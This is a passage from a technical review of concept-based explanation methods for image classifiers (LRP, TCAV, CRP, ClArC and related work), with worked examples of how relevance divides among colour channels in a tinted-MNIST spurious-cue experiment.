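and a shift of the zero point cancels out in the difference. When a white pixel becomes pure blue, the blueness detector's red and green contributions each rise by 0.5 and its blue contribution stays the same, whichever colour has the value zero.

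Deep networks satisfy this only approximately. The tint can switch neurons on or off, which changes the slopes that LRP multiplies by the pixel values. Part of the difference may therefore come from untouched pixels or from the blue values, which the tint left unchanged. If no clean copy of an image exists, the analyst has to use other images of the same class with similar brightness and area, and should check how much their totals vary before attributing a difference to the tint.

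The choice of propagation rule still affects comparisons between images. A white pixel has a blueness score of zero, so the bounded-input rule assigns no relevance to its channels. For a pure blue pixel, the rule assigns 0.5 to the blue channel and 0.25 each to red and green. Half of the increase in relevance from the white image to the blue one is therefore assigned to the blue channel, although the blue value is 1 in both.

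## Explaining a concept score instead of a class score

To explain a concept, LRP must start from a score for that concept. Anders and colleagues keep only the layers up to the one where they trained the concept vector and use the vector's linear classifier as the output.

They built this concept predictor, which they call a "CAV-predictor", to check what the concept vector encodes. They had tested a method for removing a tint's influence by adding the vector to the activations of clean images and measuring whether the method undid the damage. That test could have succeeded even if the vector encoded something other than the tint.

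### Building the concept predictor

Let $a = f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$. The linear classifier turns them into the concept score

$$g(a) = v\cdot a + \beta = \sum_j v_j a_j + \beta ,$$

where $v$ is the CAV and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the position of the boundary. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the alpha-beta rule.) The score $g$ becomes the starting relevance. Under the plain rule, activation $j$ receives $v_j a_j$, and the rules for the lower layers carry these amounts down to the pixels exactly as they would for a class. It is best to start from $g$ itself and not from a probability computed from it, because $g$ is already a sum with one term per activation.

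The scale and sign of $v$ both affect the relevance values. Doubling $v$ and $\beta$ doesn't move the boundary but doubles every relevance value, so totals for two concepts are comparable only if both vectors have the same length. The training formula that Anders and colleagues print puts images with the artefact on the negative side of the boundary. Their method for removing a tint gives the same result for $v$ and $-v$, but in a concept predictor, evidence for the tint would become negative relevance, and the analyst would have to multiply $v$ and $\beta$ by −1.

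Like any neuron's constant, $\beta$ takes a share of the score that no pixel receives, so the plain rule passes $v\cdot a = g - \beta$ to the activations. Suppose the layer has a single neuron that measures a pixel's blueness, with an activation of 1 for pure blue and 0 for white, and the classifier is $g = a - 0.5$. A blue pixel scores 0.5, of which the neuron receives +1 and the constant −0.5. A white pixel scores −0.5, all of which goes to the constant, so its relevance map is empty even though the classifier has correctly rejected the concept.

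Leaving $\beta$ out of the denominator would distribute the whole score among the activations, but this fails when $v\cdot a$ is close to zero. If the blueness neuron had an activation of 0.01, the score would be −0.49, and the neuron would receive all of it even though its contribution is slightly positive.

A bigger problem arises when a layer encodes a colour through inactive neurons. Suppose the only neuron measures the red value, so its activation $a$ is 1 for white and 0 for pure blue, and the classifier is $g = 0.5 - a$. It separates the two pixels as well as before. But for the blue pixel, the neuron contributes nothing and the entire score of 0.5 comes from the constant, so the pixel's relevance map is empty. For the white pixel, red receives −1 and the constant +0.5. Comparing the two pixels solves the problem because the constant cancels in the difference, and red relevance and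 the score both rise by 1 from white to blue. Comparing an image with a clean copy is therefore at least as important for concept scores as for class scores.

Clean images usually have negative concept scores, and some rules then assign relevance with the wrong sign. Suppose two activations contribute +2 and −3 and $\beta$ is zero, so the score is −1. The plain rule assigns +2 and −3, which correctly separates evidence for the concept from evidence against it. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive contribution to 4. The denominator becomes 4 − 3 = +1 but the score is still −1, so the activations receive −4 and +3, and both signs are wrong. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ assigns −1 to the activation that supported the concept and nothing to the other.

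The plain or epsilon rule is therefore the safe choice for the linear classifier. Anders and colleagues use the epsilon rule near the output in all their experiments, then the gamma rule in the intermediate layers and the bounded-input rule near the input. In the hidden layers, the gamma rule doesn't reverse any signs, because an active neuron has a positive summed input and the rule can only increase it. The epsilon rule has the smaller drawback of multiplying the relevance of every activation by $|g|/(|g| + \varepsilon)$, so an image close to the boundary, such as a digit with a very pale tint, loses relevance even if its individual contributions are large.

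### Encoding a colour and using it

The concept predictor does not use the layers after $l$, so its relevance map cannot show whether the class score uses the concept. TCAV tests this directly but does not involve the pixels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, propose a third kind of analysis, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which traces a class score through chosen neurons or feature maps.

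Suppose LRP uses the plain rule in every layer of a network whose only nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero. Relevance then equals value times slope. Let $J_{ji}$ be the slope of activation $j$ with respect to input value $i$, and let $c_j$ be the slope of the class score with respect to activation $j$.

| Method | Question | Formula | Layers involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept predictor | Which input values produce the concept score? | $x_i \sum_j v_j J_{ji}$ | up to $l$ |
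| TCAV | Would the class score rise along the concept? | $\sum_j c_j v_j$ | after $l$ |
| CRP | Which input values support the class through the chosen units $\theta$? | $x_i \sum_{j\in\theta} c_j J_{ji}$ | all |

A thought experiment shows how much the results can differ. Every image contains a white digit and, in one corner, a single-pixel mark that is either white or pure blue. Layer $l$ has two neurons. One measures the blueness of the mark, and its activation is 1 for blue and 0 for white. The other detects the shape of a zero using only the digit's red values, and its activation is 2 for a well-formed zero. The score for "zero" equals the activation of the shape neuron, so the later layers do not use blueness.

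The ideal concept vector for a blue mark is $v = (1, 0)$, with $\beta = -0.5$. For a zero with a blue mark, the concept predictor gives the mark's blue value a relevance of +1 under the plain rule. The class score of 2 comes entirely from the digit's red values, and the blue channel's total relevance is zero. TCAV's sensitivity and CRP's relevance for the blueness neuron are also zero. The concept predictor's result shows that the layer encodes blueness, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses blueness to recognise a zero.

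In practice, the vector is never exactly right. Suppose it is $(0.995, 0.1)$, perhaps because the blue examples contained slightly better-formed zeros. The sensitivity is now 0.1 for every image. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it is 1, the maximum. With a weight of −0.1 for shape, it would be 0. An irrelevant colour can therefore appear to have a consistent effect on a class, and the direction of that effect depends on small chance differences in the chosen examples.

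*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) tested TCAV on a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green on a noisy black background, and their colour was unrelated to the correct answer. The network classified every test image correctly. Linear classifiers could still separate red from green in its activations, and the TCAV scores for colour were significant in two of the three layers. The apparent influence of colour was positive in the first two layers and negative in the last. When the researchers retrained the concept vectors on resampled examples, TCAV scores for irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1. Because the task was known not to depend on colour, these results are good evidence that a TCAV score can be significant for a colour the network doesn't use.

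Anders and colleagues found a related mismatch between a concept's relevance map and the effect of removing that concept from the network. Some of their photographs of stoles had rounded corners as an artefact. In a deep layer, the concept predictor's relevance was on the corners, as intended. But when they removed the concept's direction from the network, the class score mainly lost relevance on the blue stole, while relevance on the corners increased. All the images with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the direction probably encoded both the corners and the stole.

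They also tested directly whether class scores depend on a concept, by shifting activations along the concept's vector. For the concept "mannequin head" in an intermediate layer, the shift lowered the average normalised score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. TCAV uses only an infinitesimal step in the same direction, so it cannot measure an effect of this size.

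A more flexible classifier doesn't close the gap between encoding and use. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, drop the assumption that a flat boundary separates images with a concept from images without it. Stripes, for example, may form one cluster of activations for tigers and another for zebras. Blue zeros and blue sevens could be separate clusters in the same way. Their method measures whether an image's activations lie closer to the positive or the negative examples:

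$$\rho(a) = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{+}) - \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{-}),$$

where $a_n^{+}$ and $a_n^{-}$ are the activations of the examples with and without the concept, and $\kappa$ is a function that is large for similar activations. A classifier based on this similarity marks out the region of the layer that belongs to the concept.

The density $\rho$ can replace $g$ as the score to explain. LRP's rules for weighted sums don't apply to it directly, so Crabbé and van der Schaar used integrated gradients. This method moves from a baseline image to the actual image in small steps, averages the slope of the score with respect to each input along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the input. This gives a value for each colour channel of each pixel, and adding the values by channel gives the channel totals. With a white copy of a blue digit as the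 baseline, only the red and green channels would receive any attribution, and their totals would add up to the change in concept density.

None of this uses the class score. The method's summary measure, the TCAR score, is the share of a class's images that lie in the concept region. In the thought experiment, it would be 0.5 if half of the zeros had blue marks and the classifier recognised them correctly, whatever the later layers did. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that TCAR scores match people's annotations better than TCAV scores do, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.52 respectively for bird photographs. But the annotations record how often a concept occurs in a class, which is what TCAR estimates, and not whether the network needs the concept. In the same experiments, input relevance for a concept correlated only weakly with input relevance for the class (below 0.25 in absolute value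 for all three data sets), so a concept map is a poor substitute for a class map.

### Following the class score through a concept

CRP connects a concept to a class with a small change to LRP. The analyst runs LRP from the class score back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every unit outside the concept to zero, and propagates the rest to the input. The resulting map $R(x\,|\,\theta)$ covers only the part of the class score that passed through the chosen units $\theta$, and its sum gives the size of that part. The analyst can also choose units in several layers, for example to find which simpler features support a complex one. In a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a feature map for "animal on branch" back to lower-layer feature maps for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

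One way to interpret a feature map is to collect the images in which it had the most relevance for a class. In a network that recognises bird species, this suggested that one feature map stood for "red spot" and another for "black eyes", and both were important for identifying a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The evidence that the first feature map responded to colour was that its sample images were all red. Like a TCAV score, this doesn't show which colour values the feature map relies on.

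Channel totals would help here, and CRP already provides what they need because its backward pass ends at the individual colour values. If $R_{pc}(x\,|\,\theta)$ is the conditional relevance of colour $c$ at pixel $p$, the total is

$$T_{c|\theta} = \sum_p R_{pc}(x\,|\,\theta).$$

The analyst only has to keep the relevance of the three colour channels separate at each pixel. Adding each channel's totals across all feature maps in a layer gives that channel's ordinary total for the class score, apart from the relevance that constants and $\varepsilon$ absorb.

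CRP is less suitable for a concept defined by examples, such as "blue tint". The tint may affect dozens of feature maps, each of which also responds to other things. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, describe a way to filter relevance by direction instead. Vielhaben and colleagues added a virtual layer at the input, and Chormai and colleagues insert one inside the network, where it rotates the activations into new coordinates and back. Each concept corresponds to one or more of the new coordinates. For a single direction $v$ of length one, the class relevance that passes through it is

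$$R_v = (v\cdot a)(v\cdot c), \qquad c_j = \frac{R_j}{a_j},$$

where $R_j$ is the class relevance of activation $j$, and $c_j$ is zero for inactive neurons. If the plain rule applies above this layer, $c_j$ is the slope of the class score, as in the earlier table. The first factor then measures how much of the concept the image contains, and the second is TCAV's sensitivity.

Chormai and colleagues learn their directions from the network, but the formula also works for a CAV if one makes the CAV the first coordinate of the virtual layer and chooses the other coordinates at right angles to it. In the thought experiment, the slightly wrong vector $(0.995, 0.1)$ has $v\cdot a = 1.195$ and $v\cdot c = 0.1$, so about 0.12 out of the class score of 2 passes through it. This describes an irrelevant colour much better than a TCAV score of 1 does.

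The formula also has an important consequence for channel totals. Under the plain rule, the concept predictor assigns $v_j a_j$ to activation $j$, while the class relevance that passes through the CAV is $v_j a_j\,(v\cdot c)$. The only difference is the factor $v\cdot c$, which is the same for all activations in an image. All the rules for the lower layers multiply shares by incoming relevance, so the factor carries through unchanged to every colour of every pixel:

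$$R_{pc}^{\text{class through }v} = (v\cdot c)\,R_{pc}^{\text{concept}} .$$

For a given image, the percentages assigned to red, green and blue are therefore the same for the concept score as for the part of the class score that passes through the concept. Two networks with identical layers up to $l$ would have the same percentages even if one relied heavily on the tint and the other almost ignored it. The networks would differ only in the factor $v\cdot c$. An analyst who already has concept totals can multiply them by this factor to get the totals for that part of the class score, without changing the lower part of the backward pass.

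Chormai and colleagues propose two ways to learn directions. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the directions through which most class relevance passes on average. These are the leading eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of images. Standard principal component analysis finds directions with large activations or large variation, so it may pick out a colour that varies a lot but does not affect the class. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into several groups of directions and adjusts them step by step so that each group has high relevance for some images. For the class "basketball", it found four groups that roughly matched the court, the players' clothing, their faces and the ball.

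Combined with LRP, both methods can give a separate relevance value for each colour, so channel totals again require only keeping these values separate. The researchers also used Shapley values, which measure the effect of adding or removing parts of the input in many combinations. To get colour totals from this version, one would have to treat a region's three colour values as separate parts.

Totals for a learned direction can still be misleading. If half of the images in the thought experiment have blue marks, the first PRCA direction is about $(0.12, 0.99)$. This is mostly shape with a little blueness, because the average activation of the blueness neuron is above zero. For a zero with a blue mark, the mark's blue value receives +0.12 through this direction and −0.12 through the remaining one. The two cancel, as they should for a colour the class ignores, but the first component alone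 shows a little blue relevance, so it is worth checking the remainder's totals too.

The published tests of PRCA and DRSA measure where relevance falls in an image. Chormai and colleagues removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels in order of relevance and measured how quickly the class score fell, with lower values meaning a faster fall. In one image classifier, a single PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for standard principal component analysis and 9.28 for a random direction. The test for DRSA gives higher scores to components that highlight different places. This works for a ball and a court, which are in different places, but not for the shape and tint of a digit, which share the same pixels. Removing a patch removes all three colours together, so neither test measures how relevance is divided among them.

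### Measuring a concept's effect over a larger step

The factor $v\cdot c$ describes the class score only near the current image. As Schrouff and colleagues point out, a high slope could lead to an increase in a class's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or merely from 0.9 to 0.92. They therefore apply integrated gradients to the activations, starting from baseline activations $a'$. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

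$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big((a-a')\cdot v\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + t(a-a')\big)\cdot v\;dt ,$$

where $h$ is the class output, usually a probability. This is again the amount of the concept multiplied by a sensitivity, but it measures the amount relative to a baseline and averages the sensitivity along the path.

The baseline can be the activations of a black or white image. Alternatively, one can remove only the concept by setting $a' = a - \lambda v$, which reduces the formula to the difference in class output, $h(a) - h(a')$. Schrouff and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ so that the activations move exactly to the boundary of the concept classifier. If $v$ has length one, $\lambda$ is then the concept score $v\cdot a + \beta$. The amount of the concept removed therefore depends on the constant $\beta$, which does not belong to any pixel in the concept predictor.

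In the bar experiment, ICS values for colour were close to zero, while those for orientation were about 50 per cent for vertical bars and −50 per cent for horizontal ones. This is the correct result for a network that ignores colour. Similarly, with the slightly wrong vector from the thought experiment and the boundary halfway between white and blue marks, removing the concept from a zero with a blue mark lowers the class score by only 0.05 out of 2.

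ICS gives one number per concept, class and image, with no breakdown by region or colour. The concept predictor could be used to divide that number among the colour channels. One would calculate the predictor's channel totals for the same image, convert them into shares, and multiply each share by the ICS value. For consistency, both calculations should use the same comparison, such as a blue digit and its white copy. The results would still not divide up the whole class score, because ICS covers only one direction, and its values for several concepts need not add up to the change in the class output.

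De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add a map to this kind of number. They subtract the average activations of random images from those of the concept examples and average the result over all positions. This leaves one weight $p_k$ for each feature map $k$. Adding up the feature maps of a new image with these weights, and replacing negative sums by zero, shows where the network detects the concept. To measure the concept's importance for a class, they apply integrated gradients to the feature maps, starting from all zeros, and combine the results:

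$$\mathrm{Attr} = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} \sum_k \tilde p_k\,\mathrm{IG}_{k,ij} .$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the concept map at position $(i,j)$, scaled to values from 0 to 1. The weight of feature map $k$ is $\tilde p_k$, also scaled, with negative weights set to zero. $\mathrm{IG}_{k,ij}$ is the class attribution of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, after a further scaling step.

The concept map has the resolution of the feature maps and shows relevance by image region, not by colour. To get a total for each colour channel, one could use each term $M_{ij}\,\tilde p_k\,\mathrm{IG}_{k,ij}$ as the starting relevance of the corresponding activation and propagate it to the input with LRP. The totals would then add up to the concept's attribution, apart from the usual losses to constants and $\varepsilon$.

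The method discards information that matters for colour. A blue tint lowers red and green values, so it may weaken feature maps that respond to red or green. Those maps would have negative weights and drop out of the calculation. In networks with more than two classes, the method also discards negative class attributions, so it cannot show that a tint counts against a class. An analyst studying colour would have to keep the negative values in both steps.

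De Santis and colleagues tested the method on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras to which they had added a tag, a letter in a coloured square. They trained five networks with different proportions of tagged images, then tested them on photographs with the wrong tags to see whether each network relied on the tag or the object. The attributions largely matched the networks' behaviour. For example, the network trained only on tagged images classified every image as a zebra unless it had a taxi or cucumber tag, and the zebra tag correctly received almost no attribution. TCAV scores for the objects barely differed among the other four networks, although those networks varied considerably in how much they relied on the objects. But each class's tag had its own colour as well as its own letter, magenta for taxis and cyan for cucumbers, so the experiment cannot show whether a network had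 learned the letter or the colour. Testing the networks on tags with the letters and colours swapped could show which they had learned, and the channel totals could then be checked against the result.

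## The coloured-digit experiment

Anders and colleagues tinted MNIST digits to give classifiers a spurious cue. The study first appeared in 2019, and a journal version followed in *Information Fusion* in 2022.

Twenty per cent of the training images of a class were tinted, blue for zeros and orange for fives, and the other digits were left white. The experiment used the small networks described earlier.

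Four out of five zeros have no tint, so the network also has to learn their shape, and the colour then adds little. This may be why some of the networks hardly used the colour. Tinting test digits of all classes shows which networks rely on it, because they will classify a blue seven as a zero.

### Finding the tinted images

A detector for poisoned images might reveal the tint to an analyst who didn't know about it. Anders and colleagues tested one such detector, Tran, Li and Madry's Spectral Signature method, on photographs with a small grey patch rather than on the digits. The method separated backdoor images perfectly from clean ones but did little better than chance with a spurious cue.

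The method takes all images with one label and finds the direction $u$ along which their activations vary most. Each image then gets an outlier score,

$$\tau(a) = \big((a-\bar a)\cdot u\big)^2 ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation for the label. Suppose the tint shifts the activations of 20 per cent of the zeros by a distance $\delta$. The variance along this direction is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times \delta^2 = 0.16\,\delta^2$. If the method picks this direction, tinted zeros score $(0.8\,\delta)^2$ and clean ones $(0.2\,\delta)^2$, which is 16 times less, so they are easy to separate.

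But zeros also differ in thickness, slant and size. If one of these causes independent variation with standard deviation $\sigma$, the method picks the tint only if $\delta$ is more than $2.5\,\sigma$. Otherwise the scores mostly measure something like thickness, and tinted zeros rank no higher than white ones. A relabelled blue seven also differs in shape, which makes the shift larger. This agrees with the result for photographs, but a bright tint covering a whole digit could cause a larger shift than a small grey patch, so the method might do better on the digits.

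### Correcting a network along the concept vector

Once the tinted images are known, an analyst can train a concept vector on them and use it to correct the network. Anders and colleagues call their family of corrections Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). One version works during training or fine-tuning, and the other adds a layer to a finished network. Both can be written as a change to the activations $a$ of a chosen layer:

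$$h(a) = a - (v\cdot a)\,v + (v\cdot z)\,v ,$$

where $v$ is the concept vector, scaled to length one. The formula removes however much of the concept an image contains and puts in the amount found in a reference activation $z$.

The projective version, P-ClArC, sets $z$ to the average activation of clean images, so every image ends up with the same amount of tint as an average clean image. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, sets $z$ to the average activation of tinted images. The analyst adds the tint to images of every class and continues to train the later layers with the correct labels. Since the tint no longer predicts the label, this training discourages the network from using it.

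Suppose a layer has one neuron for blueness and one for the shape of a zero, and the score for "zero" is the shape activation plus twice the blueness. A blue seven has a blueness of 1 and a shape activation of 0.2, so it scores 2.2 for "zero". If its score for "seven" is 1.5, the network misclassifies it as a zero. P-ClArC with the ideal vector $(1, 0)$ sets blueness to 0, so the score for "zero" drops to 0.2 and the network classifies the digit as a seven.

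The correction depends on how accurately the vector represents blueness. Suppose the vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$, a mixture of blueness and shape, and the clean zeros used as the reference have an average activation of $(0, 1.5)$. P-ClArC changes the blue seven from $(1, 0.2)$ to about $(0.98, 0.19)$, so the network still classifies it as a zero. A white seven, previously classified correctly, changes from $(0, 0.2)$ to about $(0.62, 0.67)$. Its score for "zero" rises from 0.2 to 1.9, so the network now misclassifies it too.

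*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) addresses this kind of damage. According to the paper, correcting a finished network tends to reduce performance because it shifts the activations of all images. Its method, R-ClArC, applies the projection only when the model's output, or an explanation of it, meets certain conditions. In the example, a condition that excluded white digits would protect the white seven, but it would not help with the blue seven because the vector would still be wrong.

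Anders and colleagues conclude that ClArC can significantly reduce a model's reliance on spurious cues. How much accuracy it recovers on tinted digits depends on how much the tint had cost, so a network that hardly used the colour has little to gain. Accuracy also doesn't necessarily show that the vector represents the tint. In the test that added the concept vector to clean activations, the correction succeeds with any vector $v$ of length one and for any amount $t$:

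$$h(a + t\,v) = h(a),$$

because the projection removes whatever the test has added along $v$. The correction would reverse the damage just as completely if $v$ stood for stroke thickness. The concept predictor's relevance by colour is a more direct check.

### The result for the colour channels

For the blue tint, the red and green channels received about the same relevance, and the blue channel received less. This difference was clearer when the concept vector came from layer 0, the lowest layer in the paper's numbering, than when it came from layer 1, the next lowest.

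Anders and colleagues show these results as bars without printing the percentages, so the evidence is only a ranking of the colours. They also don't give the RGB values of the tints, so the calculations below assume that blue is (0, 0, 1) and orange is (1, 0.5, 0) on a scale from 0 to 1.

A blue tint changes only the red and green values of a white digit. A vector that captures "blue tint" should therefore depend mostly on those two channels rather than on blue, and the ranking suggests that it does.

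### Why a blue tint gives relevance to red and green

The simplest detector that tells a blue stroke from a white one uses only the two values that differ:

$$f = 2 - R - G .$$

It gives 0 for white and 2 for blue. Under the bounded-input rule, red and green each have a numerator of 1 for the blue pixel, because each has a weight of −1 and is 1 below its maximum. Blue has a weight of 0, so its numerator is 0. Red and green therefore receive 50 per cent of the relevance each, and blue receives none.

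With the earlier blueness detector, $B - \tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 G$, the blue channel received 50 per cent of the relevance because the rule in effect compared the pixel with yellow. The detector $2 - R - G$ scores lowest when red and green are both 1, whatever the blue value. White meets this condition, so the rule now compares a blue stroke with a white one, as one would want.

The plain rule is not useful here because it assigns the whole score of 2 to the constant. If white were encoded as zero, the plain rule would also divide the relevance equally between red and green.

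The calculation works for any tint of a white stroke. If $t_c$ is the tint's value for colour $c$, the difference from white is $d_c = 1 - t_c$. A detector based on this difference has the weights $-d_c$. In a tinted pixel, each value is also a distance of $d_c$ below its maximum, so the bounded-input rule gives colour $c$ the share

$$\frac{d_c^{\,2}}{\sum_{c'} d_{c'}^{\,2}} .$$

For orange, the differences are 0 for red, 0.5 for green and 1 for blue. Their squares are 0, 0.25 and 1, so green should receive 20 per cent of the relevance and blue 80 per cent. Again, the most relevance should go to the channels that the tint sets to zero, which are blue for an orange digit and red and green for a blue digit.

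The orange prediction is more informative because it gives unequal shares of relevance to two colours. A method that divided relevance evenly among the values a tint changed would pass the test with blue but fail it with orange. The exact shares depend on the shade of orange. If it were (1, 0.65, 0), close to the standard web orange, green would receive 11 per cent and blue 89 per cent.

### Thick and thin strokes

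The detector $2 - R - G$ doesn't explain why blue received any relevance. One possible reason is that digits differ in stroke thickness and brightness.

Suppose the classifier adds up each colour over the whole image. A digit with total brightness $S$ has red, green and blue sums of $(S, S, S)$ if it is white and $(0, 0, S)$ if it is blue. With weights of −1 for red and green and 0 for blue, white digits contribute $-2S$ and blue digits contribute 0. The classifier needs a constant to place its boundary between the two groups, and a thin white digit, which has a small $S$, may end up on the wrong side.

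Adding a weight of +1 for blue solves the problem. White digits score $-S$ and blue ones $+S$, so a boundary at zero separates them however thin the strokes are. The blue value doesn't distinguish the two groups by itself, but it measures the amount of ink. The bounded-input rule then divides a blue pixel's relevance equally among the three colours.

By the same reasoning, the smallest weights that give white digits a score of $-S$ and orange digits a score of $+S$ are about 1.17 for red, −0.33 for green and −1.83 for blue. The table shows how the bounded-input rule would divide the relevance of a tinted pixel.

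| Tint and detector | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, difference from white only | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Blue, adjusted for the amount of ink | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Orange, difference from white only | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Orange, adjusted for the amount of ink | 37% | 5% | 58% |

A real classifier probably falls between the two detectors. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, and in a linear discriminant a strong penalty moves the solution towards the simple difference from white. For the blue tint, any detector between the two gives red and green equal shares and blue a smaller one, which is the published pattern. For orange, blue has the largest share with both detectors, but the order of red and green depends on the detector. A large blue total is therefore a safer prediction for orange digits than a particular order of red and green.

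### Other detectors with the same pattern

The ranking of the bars is consistent with a vector that represents the tint, but it doesn't identify the detector. Even the blueness detector $B - \tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 G$, whose largest weight is on blue, can produce this ranking, because filters also cover some of the black background.

A 5-by-5-pixel filter could apply this detector to each of its 25 pixels. In an image of a blue stroke, the red and green values are zero in both the stroke and the background. The bounded-input rule therefore gives the red and green values of every pixel under the filter a numerator of ½ each. The blue value has a numerator of 1 in the stroke and 0 in the background.

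Where the stroke covers 10 of the 25 pixels, the numerators add up to 12.5 for red, 12.5 for green and 10 for blue, so blue receives 29 per cent of the relevance. It would receive 50 per cent from a filter that lies entirely inside the stroke. For a long blue line two pixels wide, summing over all filter positions gives 37 per cent each for red and green and 26 per cent for blue. MNIST strokes are only a few pixels wide, so this effect could matter in the experiment. Inspecting the first layer's weights would show which kind of detector a network contains.

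How the totals are calculated also matters. Suppose one neuron in a layer is the blueness detector, another measures $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 G$, and the concept score is the first activation minus the second. A blue pixel scores 1 and a white one −1. The bounded-input rule divides these scores as follows.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pixel | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| White pixel | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
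| Signed average | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| Absolute average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Blue has the most relevance in the blue pixel alone and the highest signed average over both pixels. The absolute average, however, is higher for red and green than for blue, as in the experiment. A chart of channel totals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images went into it and whether positive and negative values could cancel.

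The less distinct result at layer 1 could have several causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Activations in a higher layer combine more filters and cover larger patches, which include more of the background. The concept vector may also pick up some of the digit's shape. And if the totals use absolute values, small errors add to all three bars. For example, an error of 0.2 in each colour changes totals of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, which raises blue's share from zero to 12.5 per cent.

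### Other colours, images and artefacts

The rule that relevance goes to the colours a tint removes holds only for white objects. If the digits were black on white paper and some were written in blue ink, the stroke pixels would change only in their blue value, from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), and a detector based on the difference would give blue 100 per cent of the relevance. If a red car were repainted blue, red and blue would receive 50 per cent each. The same blue can therefore produce three different patterns of relevance, depending on the colour it replaces. Most objects in photographs are neither black nor white, and the experiment did not include such objects.

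Pure blue is also unusually easy to analyse. A colour cast in a photograph is more likely to be a pale tint, such as (0.8, 0.8, 1). A detector based only on the difference from white would still give red and green 50 per cent each and blue nothing. But a detector adjusted for the amount of ink now needs weights in the ratio −1 to −1 to 1.8. In a tinted pixel, red and green are 0.2 below their maximum, while blue is 1 above its minimum, so the bounded-input rule gives blue 82 per cent of the relevance and red and green 9 per cent each. Blue's share therefore ranges from 0 to 82 per cent for the pale tint, compared with 0 to 33 per cent for pure blue, and the channel totals could support almost any conclusion.

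The size of the coloured area also matters. In the MNIST images, the tint covers the entire digit, but in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a coloured plaster of 30 by 30 pixels covers less than 2 per cent of the area. If each plaster pixel had a relevance of 1 and every other pixel had a relevance of 0.02 with a random sign, the absolute values would add up to 900 for the plaster and about 986 for the rest of the image. An analyst could then learn little about the plaster's colour from totals for the whole photograph, and would have to add up relevance within the plaster only.

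Finally, Anders and colleagues had added the tint themselves, so they knew which colour values had changed and could sort the images into tinted and clean ones without error. In a data set with an unknown artefact, the analyst has to form the two groups by inspection. The concept vector could then also encode other differences between the groups, as probably happened with the rounded corners and the blue stole, and these would affect the channel totals.

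## What a colour concept vector captures

Channel totals for a concept explain the score of a linear classifier, so an analyst has to check what the classifier's vector encodes before interpreting them. If a vector trained on blue digits partly encodes thick strokes, the red, green and blue totals partly explain thickness, but they look the same as totals for a vector that encodes only tint.

### Classifier weights and patterns

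A linear classifier learns whatever weights separate its two groups of examples, including weights on features unrelated to the concept. Suppose a layer has two neurons, where the first adds up a digit's red values and the second adds up its blue values. Each group contains one thin digit, with 0.5 units of ink, and one thick digit, with 1.5 units.

| Digit | Activations | Discriminant score | Pattern score |
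|---|---|---|---|
| Thin white | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Thick white | (1.5, 1.5) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Thin blue | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thick blue | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |

The second activation averages 1 in both groups, so on its own it contains no information about the tint. A linear discriminant nevertheless gives it a weight. This classifier computes

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{blue}} - \mu_{\text{white}}),$$

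where $\mu$ is the average activation of a group and $\Sigma$ measures how the activations vary together within the groups. Here the difference between the averages is (−1, 0), and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto (-2,\ 1).$$

The weight of 1 on the blue sum corrects for the amount of ink, as in the previous section's ink-adjusted detector. This improves the classifier but turns the vector away from the direction in which the tint moves the activations.

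Pahde and colleagues propose a different vector in *Navigating Neural Space* (2025). Delzer and Bender give its formula as

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a, q]}{\sigma_q^2},$$

where $a$ stands for the activations, $q$ is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others, and $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of $q$. In the example, the covariance with $q$ is −0.25 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, and the variance of $q$ is 0.25, so the pattern vector is (−1, 0). Adding it to the activations of a white digit with one unit of ink, (1, 1), gives (0, 1), which is a blue digit with the same amount of ink. Moving along the discriminant's weights until the red sum is zero gives (0, 1.5), a blue digit with half as much ink again.

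Pattern vectors are worse at detecting the tint, however. If the boundary is halfway between the two group averages, the thin white digit's pattern score falls exactly on it, and an even thinner white digit would be classified as blue. The discriminant classifies all four digits correctly by a comfortable margin. A pattern vector is therefore better for studying how the tint affects the layer or for removing it, while classifier weights are better for detecting it. Delzer and Bender report that Pahde and colleagues found in experiments that pattern vectors follow a spurious cue's direction more closely when the activations are noisy.

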